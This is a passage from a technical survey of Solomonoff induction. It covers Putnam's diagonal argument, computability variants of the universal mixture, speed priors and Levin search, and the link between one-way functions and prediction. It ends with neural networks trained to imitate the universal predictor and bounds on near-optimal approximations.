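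Some researchers interpret the missing probability as the chance that the world ends. Sterkenburg objects that if binary sequences can encode anything, they can encode the end of the world too. He sees semimeasures mainly as a technical device. No program can list exactly the computable measures, but a program can list all the lower semicomputable semimeasures. M belongs to this larger class and dominates every other member.

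### Putnam's diagonal argument

Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no algorithm can match M's guarantee and still finish its calculations. Putnam was arguing against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, which tried to define how strongly evidence confirms a prediction. *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg, 2018) explains that Putnam took Carnap to be trying to design a universal learning machine, and meant his proof to show that no such machine is possible.

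Take any computable predictor. We build a sequence against it, one digit at a time:

1. Calculate, to within 0.1, the probability that the predictor gives to a 1 as the next digit.
2. If the result is more than 1/2, write a 0. Otherwise write a 1.
3. Go back to step 1 with the longer sequence.

The predictor never assigns a probability above 0.6 to the digit that comes next, so it never learns the sequence, and its total loss grows without limit. Yet the sequence is computable, since we have just described a program that generates it.

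Laplace proposed a simple predictor that estimates the chance of a 1 as (number of 1s so far + 1)/(number of digits so far + 2). Suppose we always write the digit it rates less likely, or a 1 if the two are tied. It starts at 1/2, so we write a 1. It then gives 2/3, so we write a 0, and it returns to 1/2. Continuing this way produces the simple pattern 101010.... A better predictor could also recognise alternating digits, but the same construction would produce a different sequence that it predicts badly.

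M learns every computable sequence, which no computable predictor can do. The incomputability of M's predictions is therefore not a flaw in Solomonoff's particular definition.

Putnam believed that scientists have a method that escapes the argument. It resembles Kugel's procedure for learning from examples, with the hypotheses people have proposed as its list. Sterkenburg points out that this list works as an oracle, since no program can list exactly the computable hypotheses. If Putnam's method may use an outside source, it is hard to see why Carnap's may not. Putnam's method also doesn't determine which hypotheses people will propose or when, so its source is closer to an unspecified oracle than to a halting oracle.

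### Why the predictions cannot be approached from below

M is lower semicomputable, but M(1 | x) is not. Leike and Hutter first proved this, and Sterkenburg gives a simpler proof that adapts Putnam's argument. As a result, estimates that converge to M(1 | x) for every x cannot all be guaranteed minimums.

Putnam's construction doesn't carry over directly, because it requires us to recognise when a probability is low. With estimates from below, we can only confirm that a probability is high, so Sterkenburg's construction waits for high probabilities. It supposes that M(1 | x) could be approached from below and proceeds as follows.

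We start by writing 1s. The sequence 1111... is computable, so M learns it, and after enough 1s the probability of another 1 must exceed 1/2. We run the estimates for every number of 1s side by side until one of them confirms this. After that many 1s, we write a 0 and then return to writing 1s. The sequence made up of this beginning followed by 1s forever is also computable, so M learns it too, and the probability of a 1 must exceed 1/2 again at some point. When we have confirmed that, we write another 0, and so on.

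The result is a computable sequence with infinitely many 0s, and M assigned each of them a probability below 1/2. So M fails to learn a computable sequence, which contradicts dominance. The assumption was false, and limit computability is the strongest form of computability we can have.

M is also not the best predictor if we accept all limit-computable predictors as legitimate methods. Sterkenburg shows this by repeating Putnam's proof with a halting oracle. For any limit-computable predictor, there is a limit-computable sequence that it never learns but that another limit-computable predictor does. Moving further up the arithmetical hierarchy doesn't help, since the argument works at every level.

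### Variants of M in the arithmetical hierarchy

There are two common ways to repair the missing probability. Solomonoff's normalisation rescales the predictions at each step so that they add up to 1. In the toy machine, the chances after a 0 change from 3/5 and 1/5 to 3/4 and 1/4. The other repair is called the measure mixture, and it removes every program that prints only finitely many digits. Its formula is

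M̄(x) = the limit, as n grows, of the sum of M(xy) over all strings y of length n.

A program that stops printing after k digits is excluded once xy is longer than k digits. In the toy machine, this removes C and leaves A, B and D. The remainder adds up to 1/2 rather than 1, but we can now correct that by multiplying by a fixed constant.

Leike and Hutter placed each version in the hierarchy, classifying both the probability of a whole string and the conditional probability used for prediction.

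| Version | Probability of a string | Prediction after a string |
|---|---|---|
| M | Σ₁ but not Δ₁: lower semicomputable | Δ₂ but not Σ₁ or Π₁: limit computable |
| M, normalised | Δ₂ but not Σ₁ or Π₁: limit computable | Δ₂ but not Σ₁ or Π₁: limit computable |
| Measure mixture M̄ | Π₂ but not Δ₂: not limit computable | Δ₃ but not Σ₂ or Π₂: not limit computable |
| M̄, normalised | Δ₃ but not Σ₂ or Π₂: not limit computable | Δ₃ but not Σ₂ or Π₂: not limit computable |

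The negative results for the two versions of the measure mixture hold for particular universal machines that Leike and Hutter constructed, but not necessarily for every universal machine.

Normalising M therefore makes its predictions no harder to approximate, but removing the silent programs gives a mixture, M̄, that no ordinary machine can approximate, because whether a program prints infinitely many digits is a Π₂ question. Leike and Hutter prove this by taking a question of this kind about each number n. They write a program that prints n + 1 ones and a zero, and then keeps printing zeros for ever only if the answer is yes. Their universal machine gives this program a code of n + 2 bits and otherwise treats 0s and 1s symmetrically. M̄ therefore gives n + 1 ones followed by a zero the same probability as n + 1 zeros followed by a one if the answer is no, and the two probabilities differ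 by 2^(−n−2) if the answer is yes. If a machine's estimates of M̄ converged to the true values, comparing them for these two strings would produce guesses that converge to the right answer for every n, which no machine can do for all Π₂ questions.

### A limit-computable mixture of all computable measures

A more direct way to avoid the missing probability is to average all the computable measures, using positive weights that add up to 1. The result is a proper measure, and it dominates every computable measure, so it has the same kind of loss bound as M. According to Sterkenburg, Solomonoff proposed such a mixture in his 1964 paper and noted that it was not computable. Sterkenburg thinks it may be the more natural choice. It requires only the assumption that some computable measure produces the data, and it avoids semimeasures.

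Hutter and Muchnik defined their mixture by going through a list of all lower semicomputable semimeasures and keeping only the measures. Picking out the measures is the difficult step, and they conjectured that the resulting mixture was not even limit computable.

In August 2026 Cole Wyeth, who works on the theory of AIXI, published an anytime algorithm for a mixture of all computable measures. He had worked it out with Aram Ebtekar and with Hutter himself. The main idea is to replace defective programs rather than remove them. For each program on a list of all programs, the algorithm does the following at stage t:

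1. It treats the program's outputs as claims about a measure. Each claim states that the probability of a certain string lies in a certain interval, and later claims give narrower intervals.
2. It goes through the claims in a fixed order and allows t steps for each. It stops at the first claim that doesn't arrive in time or that contradicts the earlier ones.
3. It applies a fixed rule to choose a measure that fits all the claims it has accepted. The rule goes through the strings in alphabetical order and gives each as much probability as the claims allow.

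If the program computes a measure, every claim is accepted once t is large enough, and the chosen measures converge to that measure. If the program is defective, only finitely many of its claims are ever accepted. Suppose a program outputs the claim that the first digit is 0 with probability between 0.6 and 0.7, and then hangs. The rule settles permanently on giving probability 0.7 to the sequence 0000... and 0.3 to 1000..., which is a computable measure even though the program does not compute one.

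Every program on the list eventually represents a computable measure, and every computable measure appears at least once. The algorithm averages the current choices with fixed weights, and this average converges. It never has to determine whether a program is defective, which is as hard as determining whether a program prints infinitely many digits. Wyeth's construction uses its own list and weights, so it doesn't settle Hutter and Muchnik's conjecture for every other choice, but it proves that a mixture of exactly the computable measures can be limit computable.

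This doesn't conflict with the table, because the measure mixture M̄, despite its name, is different from Wyeth's mixture. M̄ keeps each individual input that makes the machine print for ever. Wyeth's mixture consists of whole probability distributions, none of which loses any probability. If we treat the toy machine as a single source, M̄ keeps the part of it that comes from A, B and D. C and the inputs that print nothing prevent the toy machine as a whole from being a measure, so it is not a component of Wyeth's mixture. That mixture does contain the two measures that are certain of 0000... and of 010101....

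Unlike M, Wyeth's mixture is not lower semicomputable. This may not matter much, since a predictor needs conditional probabilities, and those are only limit computable in both cases. The mixture also does not dominate M, and on some infinite sequences M's total loss is lower by an unbounded amount. So there are at least two reasonable candidates for the ideal predictor, which makes it harder to argue that M is the only correct one.

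### When to stop and predict

Leike and Hutter want ideals to be limit computable so that ordinary machines can approximate them. Sterkenburg points out that to use such a predictor, we have to commit to a prediction before the next digit arrives, so we need to decide when to stop the calculation and use the current estimate. With the toy machine, we would predict a 1 with probability 0, 1/4 or 1/5, depending on whether we stopped after 500, 5,000 or 20,000 steps.

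Suppose we follow a computable rule, such as running the estimates for 2ⁿ steps before predicting the nth digit. The estimates and the rule together form a computable predictor, so by Putnam's argument there is a computable sequence that it never learns, and we lose the guarantee that made M attractive. If we have no computable rule for stopping, no machine can carry out the method as a whole, and it is misleading to describe it as within reach. Sterkenburg adds that two ways of cutting off the calculation need not converge to the same predictions.

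Defenders can reply that this is no reason to prefer a rival predictor, because every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence. Solomonoff maintained in the abstract of a 2009 paper, included in *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, that the method's incomputability "in no way inhibits its use for practical prediction". His claim has some merit. If we limit the running time, the dominance argument still works for sources that fit within the limit, and we may be unlikely to meet the sequence on which the predictor fails.

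Research on the halting problem offers some support for stopping early. Calude and Desfontaines (2015), in *Anytime Algorithms for Non-Ending Computations*, start from the result that a program that halts, but not quickly, does so at a time with an unusually short description. Few numbers have such descriptions, so late halts can occur only at comparatively rare times. They use this to build an anytime algorithm for the halting problem with a definite cut-off, and show that the cut-off cannot be much improved. We might use a similar rule to judge when an estimate of M is unlikely to change much, but the rule would still be computable, so it could not restore the guarantee for all computable sequences.

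The defender might also say that M is the best compromise between learning everything and being computable. Sterkenburg answers that it could equally be called unsatisfying on both counts, because it isn't computable and its guarantee covers all lower semicomputable semimeasures, which is more than the computable sources required. If the aim was a universal method of prediction, he thinks we should conclude that no such method exists.

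That conclusion seems right about methods, but M can still define the correct answer. On the toy machine, for example, someone who stops after 5,000 steps and answers 1/4 is off by exactly 1/20.

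## Solomonoff induction with limits on program length and running time

The simplest way to make Solomonoff induction computable is to ignore long programs and slow ones. We choose a maximum length L, allow each program at most T steps per digit, and add up the weights of the programs that print the data within both limits. According to *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2025), Solomonoff suggested a time limit in 1964. There are fewer than 2^(L+1) programs of at most L bits, so with L = 20 and T = 1,000, each new digit takes at most about two billion steps.

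If a program p within the limits generates the data, the predictor's total loss is at most |p| bits, as it was for M. If no program within the limits does, this bound is not guaranteed, and the data may rule out every program on the list, which leaves no prediction. We can prevent that by giving half the total weight to a fair coin, which adds at most one bit to the loss.

### A sequence that defeats a cut-off predictor

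Putnam's argument shows that every such predictor fails on some computable sequence. For example, suppose only four programs pass the cut-off. Two print 0000... and 1111..., with weight 1/4 each, and two print 0101... and 1010..., with weight 1/8 each. A fair-coin model has the remaining weight of 1/4. As before, we build the sequence by writing a 0 whenever the predictor assigns a probability above 1/2 to a 1, and writing a 1 otherwise.

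| Digits so far | Still consistent with the data | Probability of a 1 | We write |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | all four programs, coin | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1111..., 1010..., coin | 5/8 | 0 |
| 10 | 1010..., coin | 5/6 | 0 |
| 100 | coin | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1001 | coin | 1/2 | 1 |

The table repeats from here on, so the sequence is 1001111.... The pattern is obvious, but the predictor gives every later digit a probability of 1/2.

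The same thing happens with larger limits. The predictor gives each digit we write a probability of at most 1/2, so the probability of the whole string falls by at least half with each digit. After a little more than L digits, that probability is too small for any L-bit program to still match the string. The sequence therefore consists of roughly L irregular digits followed by 1s forever. A program that stores the irregular digits is slightly over the length limit. A program that computes them by running the predictor can be much shorter, but it exceeds the time limit.

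If we raised both limits as the data came in, the predictor would learn 1001111..., but it would fail to predict some other computable sequence, as would any predictor with a computable stopping rule.

### Levin's search

With fixed limits, we have to guess in advance how long and how slow the right program is. Levin's search avoids this by sharing time among all programs in proportion to 2^(−length). In phase i, it runs every program p of at most i bits for 2^(i−|p|) steps. In phase 30, for example, a 10-bit program gets about a million steps, a 20-bit program gets 1,024 and a 30-bit program gets one.

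Suppose we want to solve a puzzle whose solution we can recognise, and an unknown 20-bit program would print it after 1,000 steps. Phase 29 allows that program only 512 steps and phase 30 allows it 1,024, so the search finds the solution in phase 30. If no program is the beginning of another, the shares 2^(−|p|) add up to at most 1, so phase 30 takes at most 2³⁰ steps, or about a billion. The earlier phases together take at most another 2³⁰. In *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) count every string of bits as a program, which raises the length of phase 30 to about 32 billion steps.

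In general, the search takes about 2^|p| times as long as the program p that it finds, here about a million times. This factor doesn't depend on the program's running time, so as instances of a problem get harder, the search remains slower than the best program by only a constant factor, but for a 100-bit program that constant is about 10³⁰.

The search treats one extra bit of program length as equivalent to doubling the running time. If a program p takes t steps, the search finishes running it in the first phase i for which |p| + log₂ t ≤ i, where |p| is the length of p in bits. The smallest value of |p| + log₂ t among all programs that print x is a measure of the complexity of x called Kt(x).

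### Speed priors

A predictor has no single solution to recognise, so it has to weigh all the programs that fit the data. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2002 to weigh them by how early they succeed in Levin's search. His speed prior, S_Fast, is

S_Fast(x) = the sum over phases i of 2^(−i) times the sum of 2^(−|p|) over all programs p that print x in phase i.

Filan and colleagues show that, up to a constant factor, this gives each program a weight of 2^(−2|p|)/t, where t is the number of steps it needs to print x. It therefore penalises length twice. They propose a variant, S_Kt, which penalises length once:

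S_Kt(x) = the sum of 2^(−|p|)/t over all programs p that print x.

M gives a 20-bit program that needs a million steps about 1,000 times as much weight as a 30-bit program that needs a thousand steps. S_Kt gives them almost equal weight, since saving ten bits just makes up for a thousandfold increase in running time. S_Fast again gives the shorter program about 1,000 times as much weight.

Both priors assume that the data did not take long to compute. For S_Kt, the total probability of all strings that no program can print within t steps is at most 1/t.

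The loss bounds follow from the weights. Suppose a 100-bit program prints the first n digits of a sequence within n³ steps. S_Kt gives those digits a probability of at least 2^(−100)/n³, so its total loss is at most 100 + 3 log₂ n bits. That is about 160 bits after a million digits and 190 after a billion, while M's loss never exceeds 100. More generally, if a program computes a sequence in polynomial time (at most some fixed power of n steps), the number of errors grows no faster than log n. The bound is weaker for slower programs. If a program needs 2ⁿ steps for n digits, its running time adds n bits to the bound, which is then no better than guessing every digit. A speed prior can therefore fail only on sequences that take exponentially long to compute.

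The results for the two priors differ on random sources. Filan and colleagues prove that if an efficient algorithm can calculate the source's probabilities to within a constant factor, S_Kt's loss exceeds that of a predictor that knows the source by at most the order of √(n log n). Their method fails for S_Fast because doubling the penalty on length squares the probabilities. A string of n coin flips has a true probability of 2^(−n), but the method shows only that S_Fast assigns it at least about 2^(−2n), so the resulting bound on the loss grows in proportion to n. They suspect that S_Fast is worse on random sources but have not proved it.

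| | S_Fast | S_Kt |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on a sequence computable in polynomial time | of the order of log n | of the order of log n |
| Extra loss on an efficiently estimable random source | no useful bound known | at most of the order of √(n log n) |
| Time to approximate the prior of any string of n digits | exponential in n | doubly exponential in n |
| Time along a sequence computable in polynomial time | polynomial | exponential |

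S_Kt has the better guarantee but is far harder to compute than S_Fast, because it gives long programs more weight. After k phases of Levin's search, the programs still missing can add at most 2^(−k) to S_Fast and at most 2/(k + 1) to S_Kt. Bringing this bound below 1/1,000 takes 10 phases for S_Fast and about 2,000 for S_Kt. Phase 2,000 alone takes more than 2²⁰⁰⁰ steps.

No algorithm can approximate either speed prior in polynomial time on every string. The proof adds a time limit to Putnam's construction, which also shows that M is not computable. If such an algorithm existed, a sequence built to make all its predictions wrong would itself be computable in polynomial time. The prior would then predict this sequence with errors of the order of log n, which contradicts the approximation being wrong every time.

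A predictor can be made faster by weakening its guarantee. Filan and colleagues cite a 1989 construction by Vladimir Vovk that runs in polynomial time, but the user must set limits in advance on a source's running time and program length. It has no guarantee for sources that need a higher power of n than those limits allow, whereas the guarantee for S_Kt covers every power.

### Neth's dilemma

All these computable versions involve choices that M does not, such as where to set the limits or how heavily to penalise time. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that this undermines the usual defence of Solomonoff induction. His argument runs as follows:

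1. Different universal machines give different Solomonoff priors. Defenders excuse this because the priors converge on the same predictions as data accumulate.
2. No Solomonoff prior is computable. Defenders excuse this because computable approximations exist.
3. Every computable probability measure gives probability zero to some computable sequence, by Putnam's argument.
4. Two approximations may give probability zero to different sequences.
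5. In that case, nothing guarantees that they will converge.
6. Anyone who relies on approximations therefore cannot excuse the choice of machine by appealing to convergence.

The choice of universal machine affects predictions in practice. After ten 0s, we would normally expect another 0, because "print 0s for ever" is a shorter program than "print ten 0s and then 1s". But one can design a universal machine on which the second program is shorter.

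The convergence in the first step relies on a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins. It applies to two priors p and p′ when p′ assigns positive probability to every event to which p does. As both are updated on the same data, the largest difference between their probabilities for any event shrinks to zero, with probability 1 according to p. Any two Solomonoff priors satisfy this condition in both directions, because each dominates the other. However, Sterkenburg notes that for any two of these predictors, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge.

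Neth also uses a 2018 theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart for cases where the condition fails. If p assigns positive probability to some event to which p′ assigns zero, then p must assign positive probability to polarisation. Polarisation means that the largest difference between the two priors' probabilities grows towards 1 as both are updated on the same data.

For example, let p′ be the distribution of fair coin flips, and let p give probability 1/2 to the sequence 0000... and 1/2 to fair coin flips. After ten 0s, p gives a probability of 1,024/1,025 to the 0s continuing forever, while p′ still gives this a probability of zero. Each further 0 widens the gap, and p initially gives a probability of 1/2 to the sequence being all 0s.

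A defender could require that all acceptable approximations give probability zero to the same events. The approximations would then converge, but by the third step of the argument, they would all exclude at least one computable sequence in advance. Neth objects that this assumes more about the world than that it is computable, which a universal prior was supposed to avoid.

An anonymous referee suggested a different reply to Neth, that the defender's real probabilities are those of M and the approximation is only a tool for calculating and reporting them. Similarly, a person can believe in the exact value of π and calculate with 3.14. Neth doubts that a physical agent can have an incomputable prior at all, since everything it does seems to follow from a computable one. Whether it can depends on what it takes to have a prior, which he leaves open.

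The example with 0s suggests another reply. Because p includes the fair coin in its mixture, its loss never exceeds that of p′ by more than one bit. They polarise only on data where p predicts much better. Similarly, a predictor with more computing power can include a weaker one in its mixture, and in any lasting disagreement between them, the weaker one will then predict worse. This is a good reason to prefer the larger budget. It doesn't help us choose between two machines with equal budgets, because it may be that neither predictor can run the other.

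For that case, the defender can use the bounds on speed priors. One universal machine can simulate another with only a polynomial slowdown, so the same sequences are computable in polynomial time on both. On any such sequence, two S_Kt predictors built on different machines each make only on the order of log n errors, so they can disagree about which digit is likelier only about that many times. This result is weaker than Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, but it may be enough for a forecaster.

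This reply secures agreement only if the data are not too hard to compute, which is a substantive assumption. As Neth points out, this will not surprise subjective Bayesians, who think that every prior expresses assumptions about the world.

### One-way functions and typical data

Computing a speed prior is slow because it requires running exponentially many programs. A faster algorithm might make nearly the same predictions without running them all, at least on typical data. Whether such an algorithm exists depends on whether secure cryptography is possible.

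A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert. Given f(r) for a random r, no polynomial-time algorithm, even a randomized one, has more than a negligible chance of finding an input that f maps to f(r). Nobody has proved that such functions exist, and a proof would also show that P is not equal to NP. If they exist, a cipher can turn a short random key into a long stream of bits that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from coin flips.

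Suppose the program for the cipher takes 10,000 bits and the key takes 128. M's total loss on the stream is then at most about 10,128 bits, however long the stream is. An efficient predictor that did much better than guessing would break the cipher. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, show that one-way functions rule out even much weaker forms of general-purpose learning. An encrypted message with a random key is ordinary data, yet every efficient predictor would fail on it, whereas each of Putnam's sequences is built to defeat one particular predictor. This weakens the defence that we are unlikely to meet the sequence on which a computable predictor fails.

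Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin stated a converse in 1990. They used a time-limited version of the Solomonoff prior, Qᵗ(x), which is the chance that a universal machine outputs x if we give it t random bits and run it for t steps. Hirahara and Nanashima (2023), in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference*, restate their theorem. The following are equivalent:

- No infinitely-often one-way function exists, meaning one that is hard to invert for infinitely many input lengths, though not necessarily for all.
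- There is a randomised polynomial-time algorithm A with the following property. For every distribution D that one can sample in polynomial time, there is a polynomial t₀ such that for all large n, all t ≥ t₀(n) and all δ of the form 1/k, where k is a whole number, A's estimate of Qᵗ(x) is within a factor of 1 ± δ with probability at least 1 − δ. The probability is over strings x drawn from Dₙ and A's own random choices.

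Impagliazzo and Levin left out the proof, and Hirahara and Nanashima published the first one 33 years later.

Prediction is connected to inversion because the function from random input bits to output is easy to compute. If we can invert it, we can find random bits that would have produced the data so far, then keep running the machine to see what comes next. *Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (2026) formally defines this ability as universal extrapolation, which requires an algorithm that returns random bits with nearly the same distribution as those that produced the output.

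Hirahara and Nanashima (2023) use extrapolation to prove a theorem about learning an unknown source of data. An efficient random procedure picks the source's secret state of s bits, and an efficient rule then produces one output after another and may change the state each time. A single efficient algorithm can learn every such source if and only if no infinitely-often one-way function exists. The algorithm picks a random moment among the first O(s/(ε²δ)) outputs and forecasts the next output. With probability at least 1 − δ, the forecast gives every event a probability within ε of the true one. For s = 100 and ε = δ = 0.1, the bound is a constant times 100,000 outputs.

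"Typical" data here means data with low computational depth. The depth of a string x is −log₂ Qᵗ(x) − K(x), where K(x) is its Kolmogorov complexity. It is large if x has a short program but no program nearly as short prints x within the time limit. The extrapolation algorithm's running time grows exponentially with the depth of the data. An efficient random process produces a string of depth greater than k with probability at most a constant times t·2^(−k), so it rarely produces very deep strings.

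The 2025 paper by Hirahara and Nanashima removes the restriction to typical sources, but needs a stronger assumption. It assumes that an efficient randomised algorithm can compute, for every string x of length n and every time limit t, a number between K(x) and Kᵗ(x) + O(log n), where Kᵗ(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. Under this assumption, a polynomial-time algorithm can predict every source that has an s-bit program and runs within t steps. If each output has n bits, the algorithm needs about s·n²/(ε⁶δ⁵) outputs, ignoring logarithmic factors.

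Hirahara and Nanashima's main idea is to reduce the amount of data that has to match. Generating random outputs until one agreed with 1,000 observed coin flips would take about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ attempts. They instead give the programs most of the past flips as an extra input and require only the most recent stretch to match. For a stretch of 20 flips, a constant multiple of a million attempts is enough.

Hirahara and Nanashima use the same idea to prove an unconditional result, which holds whether or not one-way functions exist. They construct a polynomial-time predictor for each exponent c and accuracy ε. If polynomial-time algorithms can predict the next bits of a family of sources to every fixed accuracy, then for each ε, one of these predictors can too. This is an efficient counterpart of Solomonoff's guarantee, where the comparison is with all efficient predictors rather than all computable ones.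 One still has to choose c, and they warn that the hidden constants may make the predictors too slow to use.

The main question, whether one-way functions must exist if NP problems are hard on average, is still open according to Hirahara and Nanashima's *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland* (2026). An algorithm that solved NP problems faster than exponential time, but not in polynomial time, would not necessarily rule out one-way functions, because their definition requires only that inversion take more than polynomial time. Quantum computers may face a similar barrier. *Universal Inductive Inference of Quantum States* (2026) proves that if certain quantum counterparts of one-way functions exist, no efficient quantum algorithm can do the analogous prediction task for quantum data from a polynomial number of observations.

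The success of machine learning doesn't rule out one-way functions. As Goldberg and colleagues point out, the theorems concern algorithms that must learn anything a small circuit can compute, and nobody has shown that the learning methods used in practice can do this.

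## Neural networks trained to imitate the universal predictor

The time-limited predictors above run a vast number of programs for every prediction. One can instead run random programs in advance and train a neural network on their output. A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Once training has fixed the weights, each prediction takes a modest amount of arithmetic, without running any of the programs.

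### Why minimising log loss gives a mixture

Training repeatedly picks a source at random, generates a sequence from it, and adjusts the weights slightly to lower the network's log loss on that sequence. The network receives only the digits, without a label identifying the source.

Suppose half of 1,600 training sequences come from a source that prints only 1s, and half come from a fair coin. All 800 sequences from the first source begin with 111, and so do about 100 of those from the coin. After three digits, the network has received the same input for all 900 sequences, so it must make the same prediction for each. The next digit is a 1 in about 850 of them. Average log loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the actual frequency, so the best predicted probability of a 1 is 850/900, or 17/18. Bayes' rule gives the same answer, since the probability that the source prints only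 1s is 8/9 after 111, and 8/9 · 1 + 1/9 · 1/2 = 17/18.

In general, if training picks each source ν with probability w(ν), a training sequence begins with x with probability

ξ(x) = the sum of w(ν) · ν(x) over all sources ν.

This is the Bayesian mixture of the sources, ξ. The expected log loss of any predictor ρ equals the loss of ξ plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence D(ξ‖ρ), which is zero only if ρ matches ξ. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, credit this account of training to a 2019 paper by Ortega and colleagues, and state that for an exact match the network must be able to represent the mixture and training must find the right weights.

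If the sources are programs for a universal machine, chosen by coin flips, the mixture is the Solomonoff prior.

### Training on the output of random programs

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, were the first to train networks this way. M is not computable, but one can sample from it by running a universal machine on random bits. They had to cut programs off at some point, so they sampled from a version of M with limits on time and length.

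Their universal machine was BrainPhoque, a variant of a minimal programming language. It has seven instructions and 17 output symbols. Each program ran for 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and could print at most 256 symbols. They compared five architectures, each in three sizes. Two of the five were LSTMs, which read one symbol at a time and update a memory, and Transformers, the architecture behind language models, which can use all the earlier symbols directly. The largest Transformer had only six layers. They trained each network on 64 million sequences.

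Separate networks trained on three kinds of data, and Grau-Moya and colleagues tested them on 6,000 new sequences of each kind.

| Training data | Standard of comparison | Result on new sequences of the same length |
|---|---|---|
| Sources where the next digit depends on a varying number of recent digits | The exact Bayesian mixture, which an efficient algorithm can calculate | The largest Transformer matched it, and the largest LSTM came close |
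| 15 tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings, all learned together | The correct answers | The largest Transformer was clearly best |
| Output of random BrainPhoque programs | A loose upper bound on the loss of Solomonoff induction | Every architecture beat the bound, and larger networks did better |

The first result is the strongest evidence that training can produce a Bayesian mixture, because the right answer was available for comparison. The third is harder to interpret, because a network can beat the bound and still be far from M. The bound comes from the length of a shortened version of the program that generated each sequence, whereas M also counts every other program with the same output.

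Grau-Moya and colleagues also tested whether networks trained only on program output could handle the other two kinds of data. Transformers transferred best to the 15 tasks and LSTMs to the digit sources. The paper calls this remarkable, but it also describes the Transformers' gain in accuracy over uniform guessing as small. When the test sequences were 1,024 symbols long instead of 256, the Transformers failed on both kinds of data. This is a serious weakness in an imitation of M, because M's main guarantee is about its predictions as the data continue.

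Most random programs print nothing interesting, so the experiments drew programs from an adjusted distribution that produced 137 times as many interesting ones. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that the mixture stays universal as long as the new distribution is a computable probability measure that gives every finite string of program bits a positive probability, and these probabilities shrink to zero as the string gets longer. Weights of 4^(−length), which double the penalty on length as Schmidhuber's speed prior does, don't qualify. On fair coin flips, the resulting mixture gives the digit that comes next a probability below 1/3 infinitely often.

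Grau-Moya and colleagues say they can't guarantee that their networks share the universality of Solomonoff induction. Putnam's argument rules out this universality for any computable predictor, including a trained network.

Later experiments with ordinary data had mixed results on transfer. *Compression via Pre-Trained Transformers* (Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) found that small Transformers could learn several kinds of data at once but generally transferred poorly to kinds they had not seen. Large networks transfer better. Genewein and colleagues cite work in which large networks trained on text also compressed other kinds of data competitively.

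### How badly a nearly optimal predictor can fail

In practice, training does not reach the minimum loss. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) calculates which of the mixture's guarantees still hold if the gap D(ξ‖ρ) is at most η bits in total over the whole sequence, not per digit.

S(μ, ρ) measures the error of ρ on a source μ. It is the sum, over all steps and symbols, of the squared difference between the true and predicted probabilities, averaged over sequences from μ. For example, a 50/50 prediction of a digit that is certain adds 1/2 to the sum.

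Their first theorem covers every source separately. If μ has prior weight w, then

S(μ, ρ) ≤ 1.1 · (log₂(1/w) + η/w),

where 1.1 is the rounded value of e·ln 2/(e − 1). The exact mixture has an error of order log(1/w), so the new term is η/w. In the universal mixture, w is about 2^(−K), where K is the length of the shortest program for μ. The bound is then of order K + η·2^K.

If η = 0.001 and K = 20, the first term is 20 and the second is 0.001 · 2²⁰, or about 1,049. With constants ignored, a gap of a thousandth of a bit raises the bound from about 20 to more than 1,000. For a 30-bit source with the same gap, the second term is about a million.

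Li and Teng also prove that nobody can improve this bound by more than a constant factor. For every η > 0, there are infinitely many sources in which some predictor within η of the universal mixture has an error of order K + η·2^K. The proof constructs the bad predictor as follows:

1. Choose a source that always prints the same sequence z, and a beginning y of z to which the mixture gives a very small probability q.
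2. Copy the mixture's predictions everywhere except at the N steps of z that follow y. At those steps, predict 50/50.
3. Each change costs at most one bit, and a sequence drawn from the mixture reaches it with probability at most q. The total gap is therefore at most qN, which stays within η if N is η/q, rounded down.
4. In the chosen source, y always occurs, so the predictor makes all N bad predictions. Each adds 1/2 to the error.

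With q = 2^(−20) and η = 0.001, N is 1,048 and the added error is 524. To get the full factor of 2^K, the beginning y must be about as improbable as the source. Li and Teng build y from m 1s, then a 0, then m digits chosen so that the whole string has no short program. The source then continues with 0s forever. So the bad predictor behaves normally on the irregular part and then guesses at random during a long run of 0s.

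For a source drawn according to the prior weights, however, replacing ξ with ρ raises the expected error by at most η·ln 2, or 0.0007 in the example. The prediction of ξ is the average of the sources' predictions, weighted by their current probabilities, so the average squared error of ρ is exactly that of ξ plus the squared distance between ξ and ρ. The two results are consistent because an error of 524 in a source with a weight of about one in a million adds only 0.0005 to the average.

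A network can therefore have a low average loss and still fail completely on a source with a 20-bit program. The encrypted streams from the previous section are a more practical example. A 10,000-bit cipher program has so little prior weight that failing on it hardly affects the average.

The same kind of result about the average holds for KL divergence, but for squared Hellinger distance the average excess can be of order √η, which is about 0.03 when η is 0.001.

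The theorems for the universal mixture apply to real networks only over a limited number of digits. If η were finite over an infinite sequence, the total error would be finite on every computable sequence, and Putnam's argument rules this out for any computable predictor. The gap between the universal mixture and a real network must therefore grow without limit as the sequence gets longer. The bounds still hold for the first n digits if η is the gap over those digits, but the worst-case bound may then be too loose to be useful. The squared error can't exceed 2 per digit, so on 256 digits it is at most 512, which is less than the bound of more than 1,000.

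Another problem is that a network trained on limited data may give probability zero to something absent from that data, which can make the expected gap infinite. Li and Teng avoid this by measuring the distance from ξ in squared error. The part of that error due to limited data then shrinks exponentially with the number of training sequences. They assume that training and test sequences have the same length, so their analysis doesn't explain why the Transformers failed on longer ones.

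They also suggest reducing the worst case by training to minimise the average of the squared log loss of whole sequences, which gives large failures more weight. The term η/w then becomes √(η/w), with η now measured in the new loss, but the bound gains a term that grows with log n.

### Different training and test sources

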